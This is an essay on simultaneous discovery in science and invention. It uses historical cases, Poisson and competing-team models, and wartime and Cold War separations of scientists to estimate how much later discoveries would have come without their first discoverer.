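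The sample gave Hancock clues to the ingredients and proved that the problem had a solution. He had been in the rubber business for about twenty years without finding one, so there is little reason to think he was about to. The pair is therefore almost no evidence of when vulcanized rubber would have arrived without Goodyear. Keeping such cases on a list raises the number of multiples and, since copying is quick, makes the typical gap between discoverers look shorter.

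Potter also left out a similar case, in which Peter Durand apparently just patented Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. Other cases are harder to settle. Werner von Siemens may have got the idea for an electric tram from the Russian inventor Fyodor Pirotsky, but all anyone seems to know is that Siemens had access to a publication that featured Pirotsky's work. Potter generally took historians' word on whether inventions were independent, so his count is probably a little high.

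Historians in turn often depend on what the inventors said, and inventors care a great deal about priority. Merton's rule of thumb was that if a biographer says a scientist had little interest in priority, the same biographer will probably report a fight over it a few pages later. One biographer called the surgeon William Halsted "indifferent to matters of priority", then about twenty pages later printed a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years. Halsted may well have been right, but inventors with this much at stake are not ideal witnesses to what they knew and when.

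Kim and colleagues' study of disruptive physics papers shows how much the definition of independence can matter. They counted 64 of their 80 hand-checked papers, or 80%, as simultaneous discoveries, including 30 in which one team had spread a result over several papers. They reasonably included these because they wanted to find every paper that shared in a breakthrough, but an author who publishes twice is no evidence that anyone else would have made the discovery. Excluding them leaves 34 papers, which represent fewer than 34 discoveries if both papers in a pair are among them.

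Kim and colleagues classed those 34 as independent because their authors acknowledged a counterpart in the text or the citations. In one, the authors wrote that they had "recently" become "aware of similar work" by another group, whose paper appeared in the same volume of the same journal. This is decent evidence that their work was nearly done when they learned of the other group's, but the two groups could still have been talking to the same people for years. Whitty gives a case where contact is certain. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson, who both proved Wedderburn's little theorem, were at the same institution during the critical period.

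Two discoverers can also work independently of each other but rely on the same earlier work. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard separately made major advances on the gaps between prime numbers. Whitty says that a 2005 breakthrough by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım, which ended a stalemate of almost twenty years, made both advances possible. The case suggests that neither Zhang nor Maynard was indispensable, but it doesn't suggest the same of the three people they relied on. Simultaneous advances at AI laboratories call for the same caution, because the laboratories share ideas and staff.

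### Where compilers look

The longer compilers look for multiples, the more they find. Li and colleagues report that Simonton needed a decade of manual searching to collect his cases. A decade spent collecting singletons would presumably have produced a long list too, so the length of his list is weak evidence of how common multiples are.

The people who compile these lists also search the histories of famous discoveries far more thoroughly than those of other discoveries. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, after he saw an image of his own bones on a photographic plate. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, describes two men in Pennsylvania who had made similar pictures six years earlier and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the type of tube Röntgen used, had noticed that photographic plates went foggy near it and blamed the plates' manufacturer. People know these stories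 because X-rays became famous enough for someone to go looking for old plates.

This makes it hard to tell whether important discoveries have more duplicates or whether historians have just searched harder for them. Suppose half of all discoveries had a second discoverer, and historians found 80% of the second discoverers for famous discoveries but 20% for obscure ones. The recorded rates would be 40% and 10%, although the true rates were equal. Hill and Stein's figures for proteins don't have this problem, because the archive records every deposited structure in the same way, and the figures still show more races for promising proteins. So part of the difference is real, but nobody knows how much of Potter's high figure comes from better searching.

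The earlier sightings of X-rays make it likely that somebody would have discovered them eventually, because the evidence kept turning up in laboratories. Ione says that some people take the sightings as proof that the discovery was inevitable, but they also suggest that it could have come later. At least three people had the effect in front of them and did nothing with it, which suggests that noticing it was the difficult part. Counting them as co-discoverers would wrongly treat their sightings as evidence that the discovery would not have been delayed.

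People also claim discoveries in the hope of money. Four Americans claimed to have discovered anaesthesia and asked Congress to decide between them. The House of Representatives passed a bill giving William Morton the credit and a payment, but the Senate did not adopt it. Standard lists count anaesthesia as a multiple with four discoverers. But Morton had been in business with one of the others, Horace Wells, and had taken advice from another, Charles Jackson. Only Crawford Long, a doctor in rural Georgia, clearly worked independently of the rest.

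A less obvious gap, which Merton pointed out, is that the records normally name the people who made a discovery but not those who tried and failed. This makes success look more certain than it was, because two successes in two attempts look the same as two successes in a hundred. In either case, if one of the two successful teams had never existed, the other would still have succeeded. But the hundred attempts would show that the problem was very hard, and that a world with only a few teams working on it might have waited a long time for a solution. Problems that nobody solved don't appear on the lists at all.

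The lists must also miss some simultaneous discoveries. Whitty says mathematicians tend to overlook them out of tact, because disputes over credit are in poor taste, and Merton believed that scientists in general played them down. The lists probably miss few that involve famous discoveries, because biographers have gone through the discoverers' letters.

### Rivals who stopped

In the late 1920s Kazimierz Kuratowski worked out which networks of points and lines can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. Whitty reports that two Americans, Orrin Frink and Paul Smith, had found the same theorem, but that their work was cut to a one-line abstract. Lev Pontryagin in Moscow and Karl Menger in Vienna also knew the result. If historians had not later investigated who found it first, the theorem would look like Kuratowski's discovery alone. Most theorems never get this kind of investigation,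 so counts of multiples must miss many discoveries that other people had made or nearly made.

Forestalling also shortens the recorded gaps between discoverers. If news reaches every rival within a year and all of them stop when they hear it, a rival who needed two more years will never finish, and every recorded pair will be less than a year apart. The recorded gaps then partly measure how fast news travels. Forestalling therefore makes multiples look rarer, but it also makes the typical rival look closer behind.

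AI researchers usually post papers online before peer review, so they learn of each other's results very quickly. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) applied Kim and colleagues' method to papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. It started with 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year that had no authors in common and that later researchers used in similar ways. Filtering left 162 pairs, of which only four were on the same topic. The paper concludes that simultaneous discovery is about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. It suggests that early posting turns parallel discoveries into successive ones, because the second team sees the first team's paper and cites it.

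That explanation is plausible, but the method may have created some of the rarity. The study confirmed a pair only if neither paper cited the other. The two teams that discovered the J/ψ particle in 1974 cited each other, so they would have failed this check. Two AI teams that reached a result separately would also fail it if the slower team cited the faster one. The filters also dropped papers with fewer than three citations from within the conference, and the slower team's paper might well be among them. The low count is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers rarely duplicate one another's work.

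Merton argued that any discovery made by only one scientist would, in principle, have been made by others if the first had not announced it. As part of his evidence, he noted that scientists keep early results secret and rush to publish before their rivals, and that a sample of leading American scientists ranked rivalry second only to curiosity as a motive. But this shows only that scientists believe they have rivals. The structural biologists Hill and Stein studied feared being scooped far more than the measured rate of scooping seems to justify, even allowing for the extra competition on promising projects.

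Merton called his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", and nobody can test it without specifying how soon the rival would have finished. One version would be that when most apparent singletons were announced, somebody else was within, say, five years of the same result. Historians could take a random sample of singletons and search notebooks, grant applications and unfinished drafts from the time. If they found serious rivals for only a small minority, this version would be wrong, provided the records were good enough to reveal such rivals.

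Whitty describes one result that might well fail such a test. In 1998 Tom Fowler proved a 1977 conjecture about colouring networks. The proof was long, needed a computer, and used difficult methods that only a small, well-coordinated group had mastered. Whitty thinks the chance of a simultaneous proof that year must have been very small. Someone else might have proved the conjecture later, but Fowler probably didn't beat a rival to it.

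Discoveries that went unnoticed offer another test, because they couldn't have stopped anyone from making the same discovery later. Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings, patterns that cover a flat surface with more than one kind of regular polygon, in 1619. Other people worked out the same classification in 1887, 1905 and 1907. Camille Jordan published most of what is now the O'Nan–Scott theorem in 1870, and Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently found it again in 1979. One suggested reason for the delay is that the theorem had little use until mathematicians were close to classifying the basic building blocks of symmetry. These cases support Merton's view that discoveries would be made again, but in both cases it took more than a century.

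Even these examples favour Merton, since people usually learn of a lost discovery when somebody makes it again. A fairer test would start with results that were never announced, such as those in private notebooks or a company's secret files, and count how many were rediscovered within ten, twenty or fifty years. If many had not been rediscovered after fifty years, it would be hard to keep believing that somebody else was close to making nearly every singleton discovery.

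## How much later would an invention have come without its inventor?

Lists of simultaneous discoveries show how often a second person made a discovery, but not how much later it would have come without the first. Probability models can help estimate this. A chance model uses the number of people who made each discovery to estimate how many discoveries nobody makes, and a model of competing teams estimates the delay from the strength of the competition. Small changes in the assumptions can change the estimated delay from months to decades.

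### A chance model of discovery

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared scientists who don't know what the others are doing to a thousand blindfolded men reaching at random for a thousand apples on a tree. The apples are possible discoveries. Some men get an apple to themselves, others grab the same apple as someone else, and many apples stay on the tree.

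If many people each have a small chance of making a particular discovery, the number who succeed, N, follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of exactly k finders is

P(N = k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

where μ is the average number of finders per possible discovery, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

In Price's orchard, μ is 1 when there is one man for every apple. The formula then predicts that 37% of the apples stay on the tree, 37% are picked by one man, and 26% are picked by two or more. Historians can study only the 63% that somebody picked, and 42% of those had more than one picker. Multiples could therefore make up 42% of known discoveries even if the world missed more than a third of the discoveries it could make. This weakens Kroeber's argument that multiples prove discoveries were bound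 to come.

We can estimate μ for real discoveries without counting singletons, which is useful because some singletons are forestalled multiples. In a Poisson distribution, the number of discoveries with three finders divided by the number with two equals μ/3. In a 1961 paper, Merton sorted 264 multiples by number of finders and counted 179 doublets and 51 triplets. These counts give a μ of about 0.85, close to the value in Price's orchard.

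| Number of finders | Merton's multiples | Poisson prediction for 264 multiples, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The prediction is good for doublets, triplets and quadruplets, which make up most of the list, but far too low for the largest multiples. Some of this gap may arise because people compiling lists are more likely to miss a discovery with two claimants than one with nine. Missing doublets would also inflate the estimate of μ. If Merton had found every triplet but only half of the doublets, the true μ would be about 0.43, and 65% of possible discoveries would never be made.

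Potter's count gives a similar μ by a different method. He found more than one success or near-success for 72 of about 190 famous inventions, or 38%. A Poisson distribution with a μ of about 0.89 gives the same share among inventions with at least one finder. That distribution also implies that Potter's 190 are only 59% of the inventions people could have made, and that about 130 others of similar importance went unmade between 1800 and 1970, which may well be true, though nobody can list them.

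The 38% is a share of inventions. The share of inventors whose invention was also made by someone else is higher, because every multiple has at least two inventors. With μ at 0.89, the 190 inventions would have about 287 successful inventors. Of these, 118 would be sole inventors and 169 would share the other 72 inventions, so 59% of inventors would share theirs with someone else. The formula gives the same result. When people succeed or fail independently, one person's success doesn't change anyone else's chances, so the number of other inventors still averages μ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−μ).

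The right estimate is therefore 38% for someone who picks a famous invention and asks whether it had a second inventor, and 59% for someone who has just made an invention and doesn't know whether others have made it too.

### Discoveries that nobody makes

*Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton's collection of summaries of his own papers, describes his 1978 test of the chance model on the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. The Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in how many discoveries had two finders, three finders and so on. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that gets the numbers for two and three finders about right will account for most of the variation, however badly it fits the rest.

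In 1979 he used data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations of multiples: the spirit of the age, individual genius, and chance. He checked whether the distribution of multiples looked the same within single disciplines, and how a person's eminence was related to taking part in multiples and to being first. Chance explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the age.

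Simonton concluded that people miss a large share of possible discoveries, and that scientific and technical progress is therefore largely indeterminate. He thought luck matters so much that the theory of great geniuses holds up no better than the theory that society determines what people discover.

A Poisson distribution doesn't by itself support this conclusion. If μ were 3, each scientist would still succeed or fail by chance, but 95% of possible discoveries would be made by someone. Simonton's case depends on μ being near 1, and his estimate of μ depends on how well one can infer the number of missed discoveries from a list of those people made.

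In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a different model, in which news of one scientist's success makes others less likely to make the same discovery. Statisticians call this effect negative contagion. Simonton replied in 1986 that the simple Poisson model is the version of theirs with no contagion, and that the two made nearly the same predictions. Both implied that more than a third of possible discoveries are never made. He also estimated the contagion from his own list, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's. In all three it was small and positive, not negative as Brannigan and Wanner had proposed.

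Positive contagion would mean that one discovery makes a second discovery of the same thing slightly more likely, but the same pattern appears when some discoveries are more popular than others. A discovery with one known finder is then more likely to be a popular one, and so to have a second finder. Counts alone can't separate these explanations. News of a discovery may well have been stopping rivals, as Brannigan and Wanner thought, while differences in popularity hid the effect.

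Simonton used computer simulations, also published in 1986, to show a more serious limit. He built six models based on the same chance mechanism. In the later ones, the supply of discoveries could run out, scientists could hear of other people's successes and failures, and some discoveries could be easier than others. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but they produced different numbers of "nulltons", his word for discoveries that nobody makes.

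Merton's list shows how large the disagreement can be. If μ varies between discoveries and follows an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few high ones, the number of discoveries falls by a constant factor with each extra finder. A factor of 0.37 suits Merton's list. This model predicts 166 doublets, 62 triplets, 23 quadruplets, 8 quintuplets and 5 larger multiples, which fits the small multiples a little worse than the simple Poisson does and the large ones much better. But the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes rises from 37% to 63%.

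Li and colleagues accept that the long tail they found in Merton's list and elsewhere undermines his mathematics, but they think it supports his belief in inevitability. If the long tail comes from differences in popularity, a few popular discoveries would have many potential finders and the rest would have fewer than the average suggests, which would be evidence against inevitability for most discoveries.

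### From a count to a delay

In Price's orchard, each man reaches only once, so an apple that everyone misses is never picked. But real scientists keep trying, and a discovery that nobody makes this year may come next year or in fifty years. Estimating the delay requires a model that includes time.

A team's discovery rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that it solves a problem, given that it has not yet done so. At a constant rate of 0.1 a year, a team takes ten years on average. If n teams with the same constant rate work independently, their rates add to nλ, and the first success takes 1/(nλ) years on average. With five teams at a rate of 0.1 each, the first success would take an average of two years.

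Suppose one of the five has just succeeded, and someone asks how long the world would have waited without it. Four teams are left, with a combined rate of 0.4 a year. A constant rate means that a team's chances next year don't depend on how long it has already worked, so the four would have needed another 2.5 years on average. In general, removing the winner adds

1 / ((n − 1)λ)

years. Removing a team before anyone knows who will win costs much less. Starting with four teams instead of five raises the average wait from 2 years to 2.5, an increase of only half a year. The general formula is

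1 / ((n − 1)λ) − 1 / (nλ) = 1 / (n(n − 1)λ)

The delay is a fifth as large because the missing team would have had only a one-in-five chance of winning. Removing a team that would have lost doesn't change the date.

A historian asking about Bell, who is known to have won, needs the larger figure, while a funder deciding whether to support a fifth team, or a researcher deciding whether to join one, needs the smaller. Both figures can be correct for the same race, even though one delay is five times the other.

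These are averages, and actual delays would vary a lot. If the average delay is 2.5 years, there is a one-in-three chance that a rival would have finished within a year of the winner, and a one-in-ten chance that the delay would have been longer than 5.8 years. Near-ties are therefore common even when the average delay is years long.

For the same reason, we can learn very little from a single pair of dates. By Ogburn's dates, Leibniz reached calculus five years after Newton. If rivals succeed at a constant rate, a five-year gap gives a 95% confidence interval for the average delay of 16 months to nearly 200 years. Collecting many pairs would narrow that range if every rival kept working after the first announcement. But when rivals stop on hearing the news, the recorded gaps are too short.

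The share of discoveries that had a second finder is more useful, provided that someone knows how long rivals had to finish. Let D be the average delay without the winner, and w the time between the winner's success and the moment when the news stops everyone else. The share s with a second finder is then

s = 1 − e^(−w/D)

which gives D = −w / ln(1 − s), where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting in Potter's 38% makes D about 2.1 times w. If news stopped inventors after a year, the average delay would be about two years, and if they carried on for five years before they heard, it would be more than ten. Nobody has measured w for Potter's inventions, so his 38% is compatible with both.

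Hill and Stein's data on promising proteins suggest that when several capable teams are pursuing a major advance, there is about a 10% chance of a rival finishing within months of the winner. If "within months" means three to six months, the formula gives an average delay of about two to five years without the winner. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from structural biology to other fields and assumes that the chance of success stays constant.

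### Some ideas would wait much longer than others

Clancy made a similar calculation for ordinary research, imagining a researcher who drops a one-year project that had a 2–3% chance of being scooped. If other people still have a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). If the project would have taken two years with the same total risk, the yearly chance is about half as large and the probability rises to 74–82%.

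If important ideas each have a 10% chance of being found in a given year, as Clancy suggests, only 12% would still be unfound after 20 years. He concludes that the major ideas would have been found anyway, but the minor ones could easily have been different. That contrast seems right, but 10% a year is still quite slow. The average wait would be about ten years, and the median six or seven. An important idea could be nearly certain to arrive within a generation and still be much too late for the people who wanted it.

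Clancy points out that his calculation treats all ideas as equally likely to be found. When they differ, using the average rate underestimates the wait. Suppose half of the important ideas have a 2% chance of being found each year and the other half have an 18% chance, so the average is still 10%. After 20 years, 67% of the slow ideas and 2% of the fast ones would remain. That is 34% of all the ideas, almost three times the 12% that the average rate implies. The average wait would be 28 years instead of 10.

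Nearly all the ideas left after 20 years would be slow ones, so their average chance of being found would be little more than 2% a year. The longer an idea has gone unfound, the longer one should expect to keep waiting, even though no idea has become harder to find. But nine out of ten of the ideas found in the first year would be fast ones, so if somebody makes a discovery soon after it becomes possible, other people would probably have made it soon as well.

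Clancy also allows for the chance of finding an idea to change over time. It may rise as people learn more about the surrounding subject, or fall as researchers move on to other problems.

The delay is shorter if discovery rates rise as teams work, because the rivals have also made progress by the time the winner succeeds. Constant rates would mean that rivals who have worked for years are no closer to success than on their first day, which is hard to believe of most engineering. Suppose instead that each of five teams has a discovery rate that starts at zero and grows in proportion to the time it has worked. If the first success still takes two years on average, losing the winner delays the invention by 1.2 years instead of 2.5, and losing a team before the outcome is known delays it by about three months instead of six.

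The delay can be shorter still when every team is waiting for the same thing. If five teams need a new kind of battery, and each could finish within six months of getting one, then removing any one team can delay the invention by at most a few months, no matter how long they had been working before the battery came.

Falling rates have the opposite effect. A rival who would probably have solved a problem in 1950 may have retired by 1960, and younger scientists may not know that the problem exists. A discovery missed at first could then come much later than one would expect from the number of people who once worked on it.

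### Losing more than one contributor

If the winner in the five-team race had never existed, the discovery would have come 2.5 years later on average, when the runner-up made it. If only the runner-up had never existed, the discovery would have come at the same time. If neither had existed, it would have come 5.8 years later on average, because the third team would have finished 3.3 years after the runner-up. Adding the two separate delays gives only 2.5 years, so it understates the effect of losing both teams.

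When several people make the same discovery independently, we can infer that each of them was dispensable, but not that all of them were, though people often speak as if we could. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, so it would have come without either one, but we can't infer what would have happened without both. Kroeber assumed that others were close behind Wallace, but in the five-team example each further team is on average further behind than the last.

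The same thing happens when teams disappear before the race starts. Removing one of five teams delays the invention by half a year, removing two delays it by 1.3 years, three by 3 years and four by 8 years. Four separate half-year delays would total only 2 years. Removing four teams together causes a longer delay because each team could have succeeded if the others failed.

Merton made this point to funders in 1963, without the formulas. Soviet and Western governments worried about paying several groups to do the same research. Merton accepted that duplication might be wasteful for routine problems, which are bound to be solved once a scientist works on them seriously. But he thought that cutting the number of grants for a basic problem to one or a few could make a discovery "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He added that nobody knows how many competent people it takes to make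 a solution likely within a given period, because the records rarely show how many people tried and failed.

Merton wanted a way to calculate the best amount of duplication, the point beyond which another team would add little. If each team has a rate of 0.1 a year, one team has a 39% chance of solving the problem within five years, two have 63%, five have 92% and ten have 99%. Going from five teams to ten adds only 7 percentage points, while going from five to one removes 53. Funders rarely know this rate in advance, which makes the best number of teams hard to find. If the true rate were 0.02, ten teams would have only a 63% chance.

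Real teams are also unequal. Merton's view that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists corresponds here to a team with a much higher λ. Suppose one team has a rate of 0.3 and four others have 0.05 each. The total is still 0.5, so the discovery still takes two years on average. But losing the strong team at the start adds three years, while losing one of the others adds less than three months. A field with many teams can therefore still depend heavily on one of them, and we can't tell whether it does by counting teams.

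These formulas all assume that the remaining teams carry on as before. If the members of the lost team joined its four rivals and were equally productive there, the combined rate would stay the same and the invention would arrive no later. Losing a rival could also slow the others, since Bell worked faster after hearing about Gray's experiments. If losing one of five equal teams slowed the other four by a tenth, the delay would grow from 6 months to about 9. The telephone's delay without Bell might therefore depend on whether he took up another profession or joined Gray.

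Delays add up when each advance depends on the one before. If losing one contributor to each of ten such advances delays every step by half a year, the last advance comes five years late. If the ten are instead independent parts of one machine, people can work on them at the same time, and the machine can be completed as soon as the last part is finished. Most technologies involve both dependent and independent advances.

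The people who could have replaced a missing contributor are often contributors themselves. The person who made the second or fourth advance in a series, for example, might have made the third if its discoverer had not. Removing either person might cause very little delay, because the other could do the work. Removing a whole laboratory or research community removes both, and the delay could be many times the sum of the delays from removing each member alone.

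## Do important discoveries sometimes wait decades for anyone to make them?

War and secrecy have sometimes kept news of a discovery from people who might have made it themselves. Their later work gives some idea of how long the discovery would have taken without its first discoverer.

### Scientists divided by war

The First World War split most of the world's scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the split partly from the stamps Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. Allied scientists then boycotted their colleagues from the Central countries until 1926.

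To see how research changed, Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers in 160 leading journals. They used a program that matches related words, such as "manifold" and "topology", as well as identical ones. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title by someone else in the same country and the most similar one from the enemy camp. After 1914, similarity to enemy papers fell by a moderate 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from home. Similarity to papers from friendly foreign countries did not fall significantly.

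This means scientists on the two sides worked on different topics, which is much weaker evidence against inevitability than a missing breakthrough would be. People choose topics partly based on what they read. An American chemist who never saw a German paper would not write a follow-up to it, so the titles would become less similar even if both sides made every major discovery. The measure also gives an ordinary paper as much weight as a revolutionary one. Lack of news can't be the only reason for the gap, because it barely shrank, from 0.46 standard deviations during the war to 0.43 after the boycott, when German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before.

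The separation was also too short to reveal long delays. If an Allied rival would have needed five more years, on average, to match a German discovery, then at a constant discovery rate the rival had about a one-in-four chance of matching it in the 500 days before the journal arrived. News also reached the Allies through neutral countries. Arthur Eddington in Cambridge learned of general relativity in 1916 from Willem de Sitter in the Netherlands, months after Albert Einstein finished it in Berlin.

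Iaria and colleagues also measured how much scientists' work suffered when they lost foreign research, which is better evidence of how replaceable that research was. If American biochemists could easily have made the German discoveries they were missing, they would have lost little. The war disrupted everyone, so a general fall in output would not show that the missing research was hard to replace. Even the journal *Nature* became noticeably thinner between 1915 and 1919, according to *The Impact of World War I on Relativity* (2017). Iaria and colleagues therefore compared fields that had relied on top research from the enemy camp with those that had relied on research from home. American biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to that of American biologists. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination. Those who had depended on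 the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much as those who had depended on the top 3%.

Scientists therefore seem to have had no quick substitute at home for the best foreign work. But Iaria and colleagues do not identify any discovery that one side had and the other lacked for years.

### The Cold War and other secrets

The Cold War kept American and Soviet mathematicians apart for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted both groups' papers by field from 1984 to 1989. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 on statistics.

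Borjas and Doran attribute much of the difference to where particular mathematicians happened to start work. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted the young Vladimir Arnold, and the United States had no such pair. They also say that Soviet mathematicians never replicated the American work on manifolds that John Milnor and Raoul Bott began. That seems too strong, since Sergei Novikov of Moscow won a Fields Medal in 1970 for work on the topology of manifolds. Politics and money also mattered. Statistics was dangerous in the Soviet Union because it meant handling sensitive data, and the state spent less than the United States on fields that needed equipment.

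Clancy takes this history to suggest that one side often went decades without making discoveries the other had made. The direct evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the best anecdote is about a problem that Persi Diaconis could not solve for twenty years. After 1990, the share of Americans' citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled, and the share going to Soviet papers from before 1990 rose 40% above its earlier trend. These figures show only that Americans had not been reading much Soviet work, because an American who first cited a Soviet theorem in 1991 might have known an American version of it for years.

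One of Borjas and Doran's examples of unread research is a rediscovery. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite launched the previous August had found a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and the finding had already appeared in English translation. The Americans missed the news but found the belt themselves only about two years later.

As a better test, Clancy proposes counting how many of the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West had a Western counterpart. Without that count, we have only individual cases. Leonid Kantorovich in Leningrad worked out linear programming, a method for dividing limited resources among competing uses, in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it independently in the United States in 1947. Stephen Cook in Toronto published a central theorem about hard computing problems in 1971,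 and Leonid Levin in Moscow published the same theorem in 1973.

Secret research provides similar cases. Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method in 1977. IBM's cryptographers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, but kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990.

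The gaps in these four cases are two, four, eight and sixteen years. They are better than most recorded gaps for estimating how long a discovery would have waited without its first discoverer, because the second discoverers did not know about the earlier work. They are still biased towards short waits, since they exclude discoveries that nobody has made a second time.

### Discoveries that came too early

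In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, John Wentworth asked readers for discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. His tentative list was Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. Special relativity is a poor choice, because Hendrik Lorentz had published its main equations in 1904 and Henri Poincaré corrected them in June 1905, the same month that Einstein submitted his paper. Einstein later said the theory had been ripe for discovery.

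Mendel looks like a stronger case. Charles Naudin in France noticed that first-generation plant hybrids look alike while their offspring vary. He guessed that the parents' characters separate again in the pollen and egg cells, but he did not count the different types. In an experiment with snapdragons, Darwin counted 88 plants of the common form and 37 of a rare one. That is fairly close to Mendel's three-to-one ratio, but Darwin did not infer a law from it.

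Mendel was thirty-five years ahead of everyone else, but the history of genetics might have been much the same without him, because biologists ignored his paper until others had found the same pattern. A reply to *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* points out that we can be sure nobody else was close to a discovery only if it went unnoticed for a long time, in which case it probably had little effect.

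By 1900 biologists had watched chromosomes divide and were arguing about whether heredity came in separate units, so they were ready for Mendel's laws. His paper probably still helped, because it was very clear, and historians disagree about how much the three rediscoverers had understood before they read it. Without Mendel, genetics might have begun a few years later than it did, but not thirty-five years later.

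Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift has a similar history. It seemed absurd to most geologists at the time, but the science writer Ball (2016) notes that several other people had the same idea. Geologists accepted it only after the discovery of seafloor spreading in the 1960s. Acceptance depended on surveys of the ocean floor, so it would probably have come at about the same time without Wegener.

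A discovery that disappeared and then impressed people as soon as it turned up again would be better evidence. Évariste Galois's theory of which equations can be solved by a formula comes fairly close. Galois died in 1832, aged twenty, and Joseph Liouville published Galois's main paper in 1846. Nobody else found the theory in those fourteen years. Niels Abel had been working towards it, but he died in 1829. Even after 1846, most mathematicians took about twenty years to make much use of it.

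### Einstein and Shannon

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a much better candidate than special relativity for a discovery that would have waited decades without him. Einstein started in 1907 from the idea that a falling person feels no weight. By 1913, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, he was describing gravity as the curvature of space and time. David Hilbert was working on the final equations at the same time as Einstein in November 1915, but this is weak evidence of simultaneous invention because Einstein had lectured on the unfinished theory at Hilbert's university that summer. Hilbert might have completed the last step without Einstein, but that doesn't mean anyone else would have taken the earlier ones.

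The work of the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström gives a better idea of what physicists might have done without Einstein. In 1912 and 1913, partly in response to Einstein's criticism, he developed a simpler theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity. It predicted that gravity does not bend light, and it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, so physicists would have had a reason to keep looking for a better theory. But astronomers would have had less reason to photograph stars near the eclipsed Sun, as British astronomers did in 1919 to test Einstein's prediction that gravity bends light.

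In the 1950s and 1960s, Richard Feynman and other physicists found a second route to general relativity. They derived Einstein's equations from particle physics by assuming that a massless particle of a certain kind carries the force of gravity. Someone would therefore almost certainly have found the theory eventually without Einstein. But these physicists knew what answer they were looking for, and nobody had the necessary particle theory until the late 1930s. A delay of ten to forty years seems plausible, and that range would be hard to narrow.

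Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Labs, published his theory of information in 1948. Wentworth argues in *Leading The Parade* that without Shannon, the core ideas would probably have taken decades to arrive. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations twenty years earlier, and Wentworth knows of nobody who made significant progress in between. He also sees no new demand, data or tool that would explain why the theory came when it did.

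During the Second World War, engineers built radar, scrambled secret telephone calls and learned to send speech as digital pulses. Shannon wrote a classified report on cryptography in 1945 that contained many of the ideas in his 1948 theory of information. Other people were close by 1948. Norbert Wiener published nearly the same measure of information that year, and William Tuller at MIT and Jacques Laplume in France derived formulas much like Shannon's for how much information a noisy channel can carry.

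None of the others who had the formula had Shannon's most surprising result, his proof that a noisy channel has a maximum rate below which suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes. Engineers had generally assumed that fewer errors meant slower transmission. Without Shannon, the formula would have appeared at about the same time, but the theorem could have taken years longer. A wait of decades seems unlikely, though, because several people already had the formula.

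A long period without progress is weak evidence that nobody is close to a discovery. The ingredients of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter cites in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily. Yet Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were working on the same idea in Moscow in the early 1950s. Wartime radar had given American and Soviet physicists microwave equipment and practice in using it.

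### Accidental discoveries

Most of the exceptions Lemley finds to simultaneous invention were accidents. Mould contaminated one of Alexander Fleming's bacterial cultures and killed the bacteria, which led to penicillin. Wilson Greatbatch picked the wrong resistor out of a box while building a circuit and ended up with a pacemaker. Louis Daguerre put a failed photographic plate in a cabinet, where fumes from spilled mercury developed the image.

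When a discovery depends on an accident, its timing is hard to predict, but other people may still make the same discovery soon afterwards. Whether they do depends on how often the accident happens and how many people would recognise what they had seen. Several of Lemley's exceptions had rivals. He notes that William Henry Fox Talbot invented photography independently of Daguerre, and that others may have made Fleming's discovery too. In 1958, two years before Greatbatch's pacemaker was first implanted, surgeons in Sweden implanted one built by Rune Elmqvist, although it soon failed.

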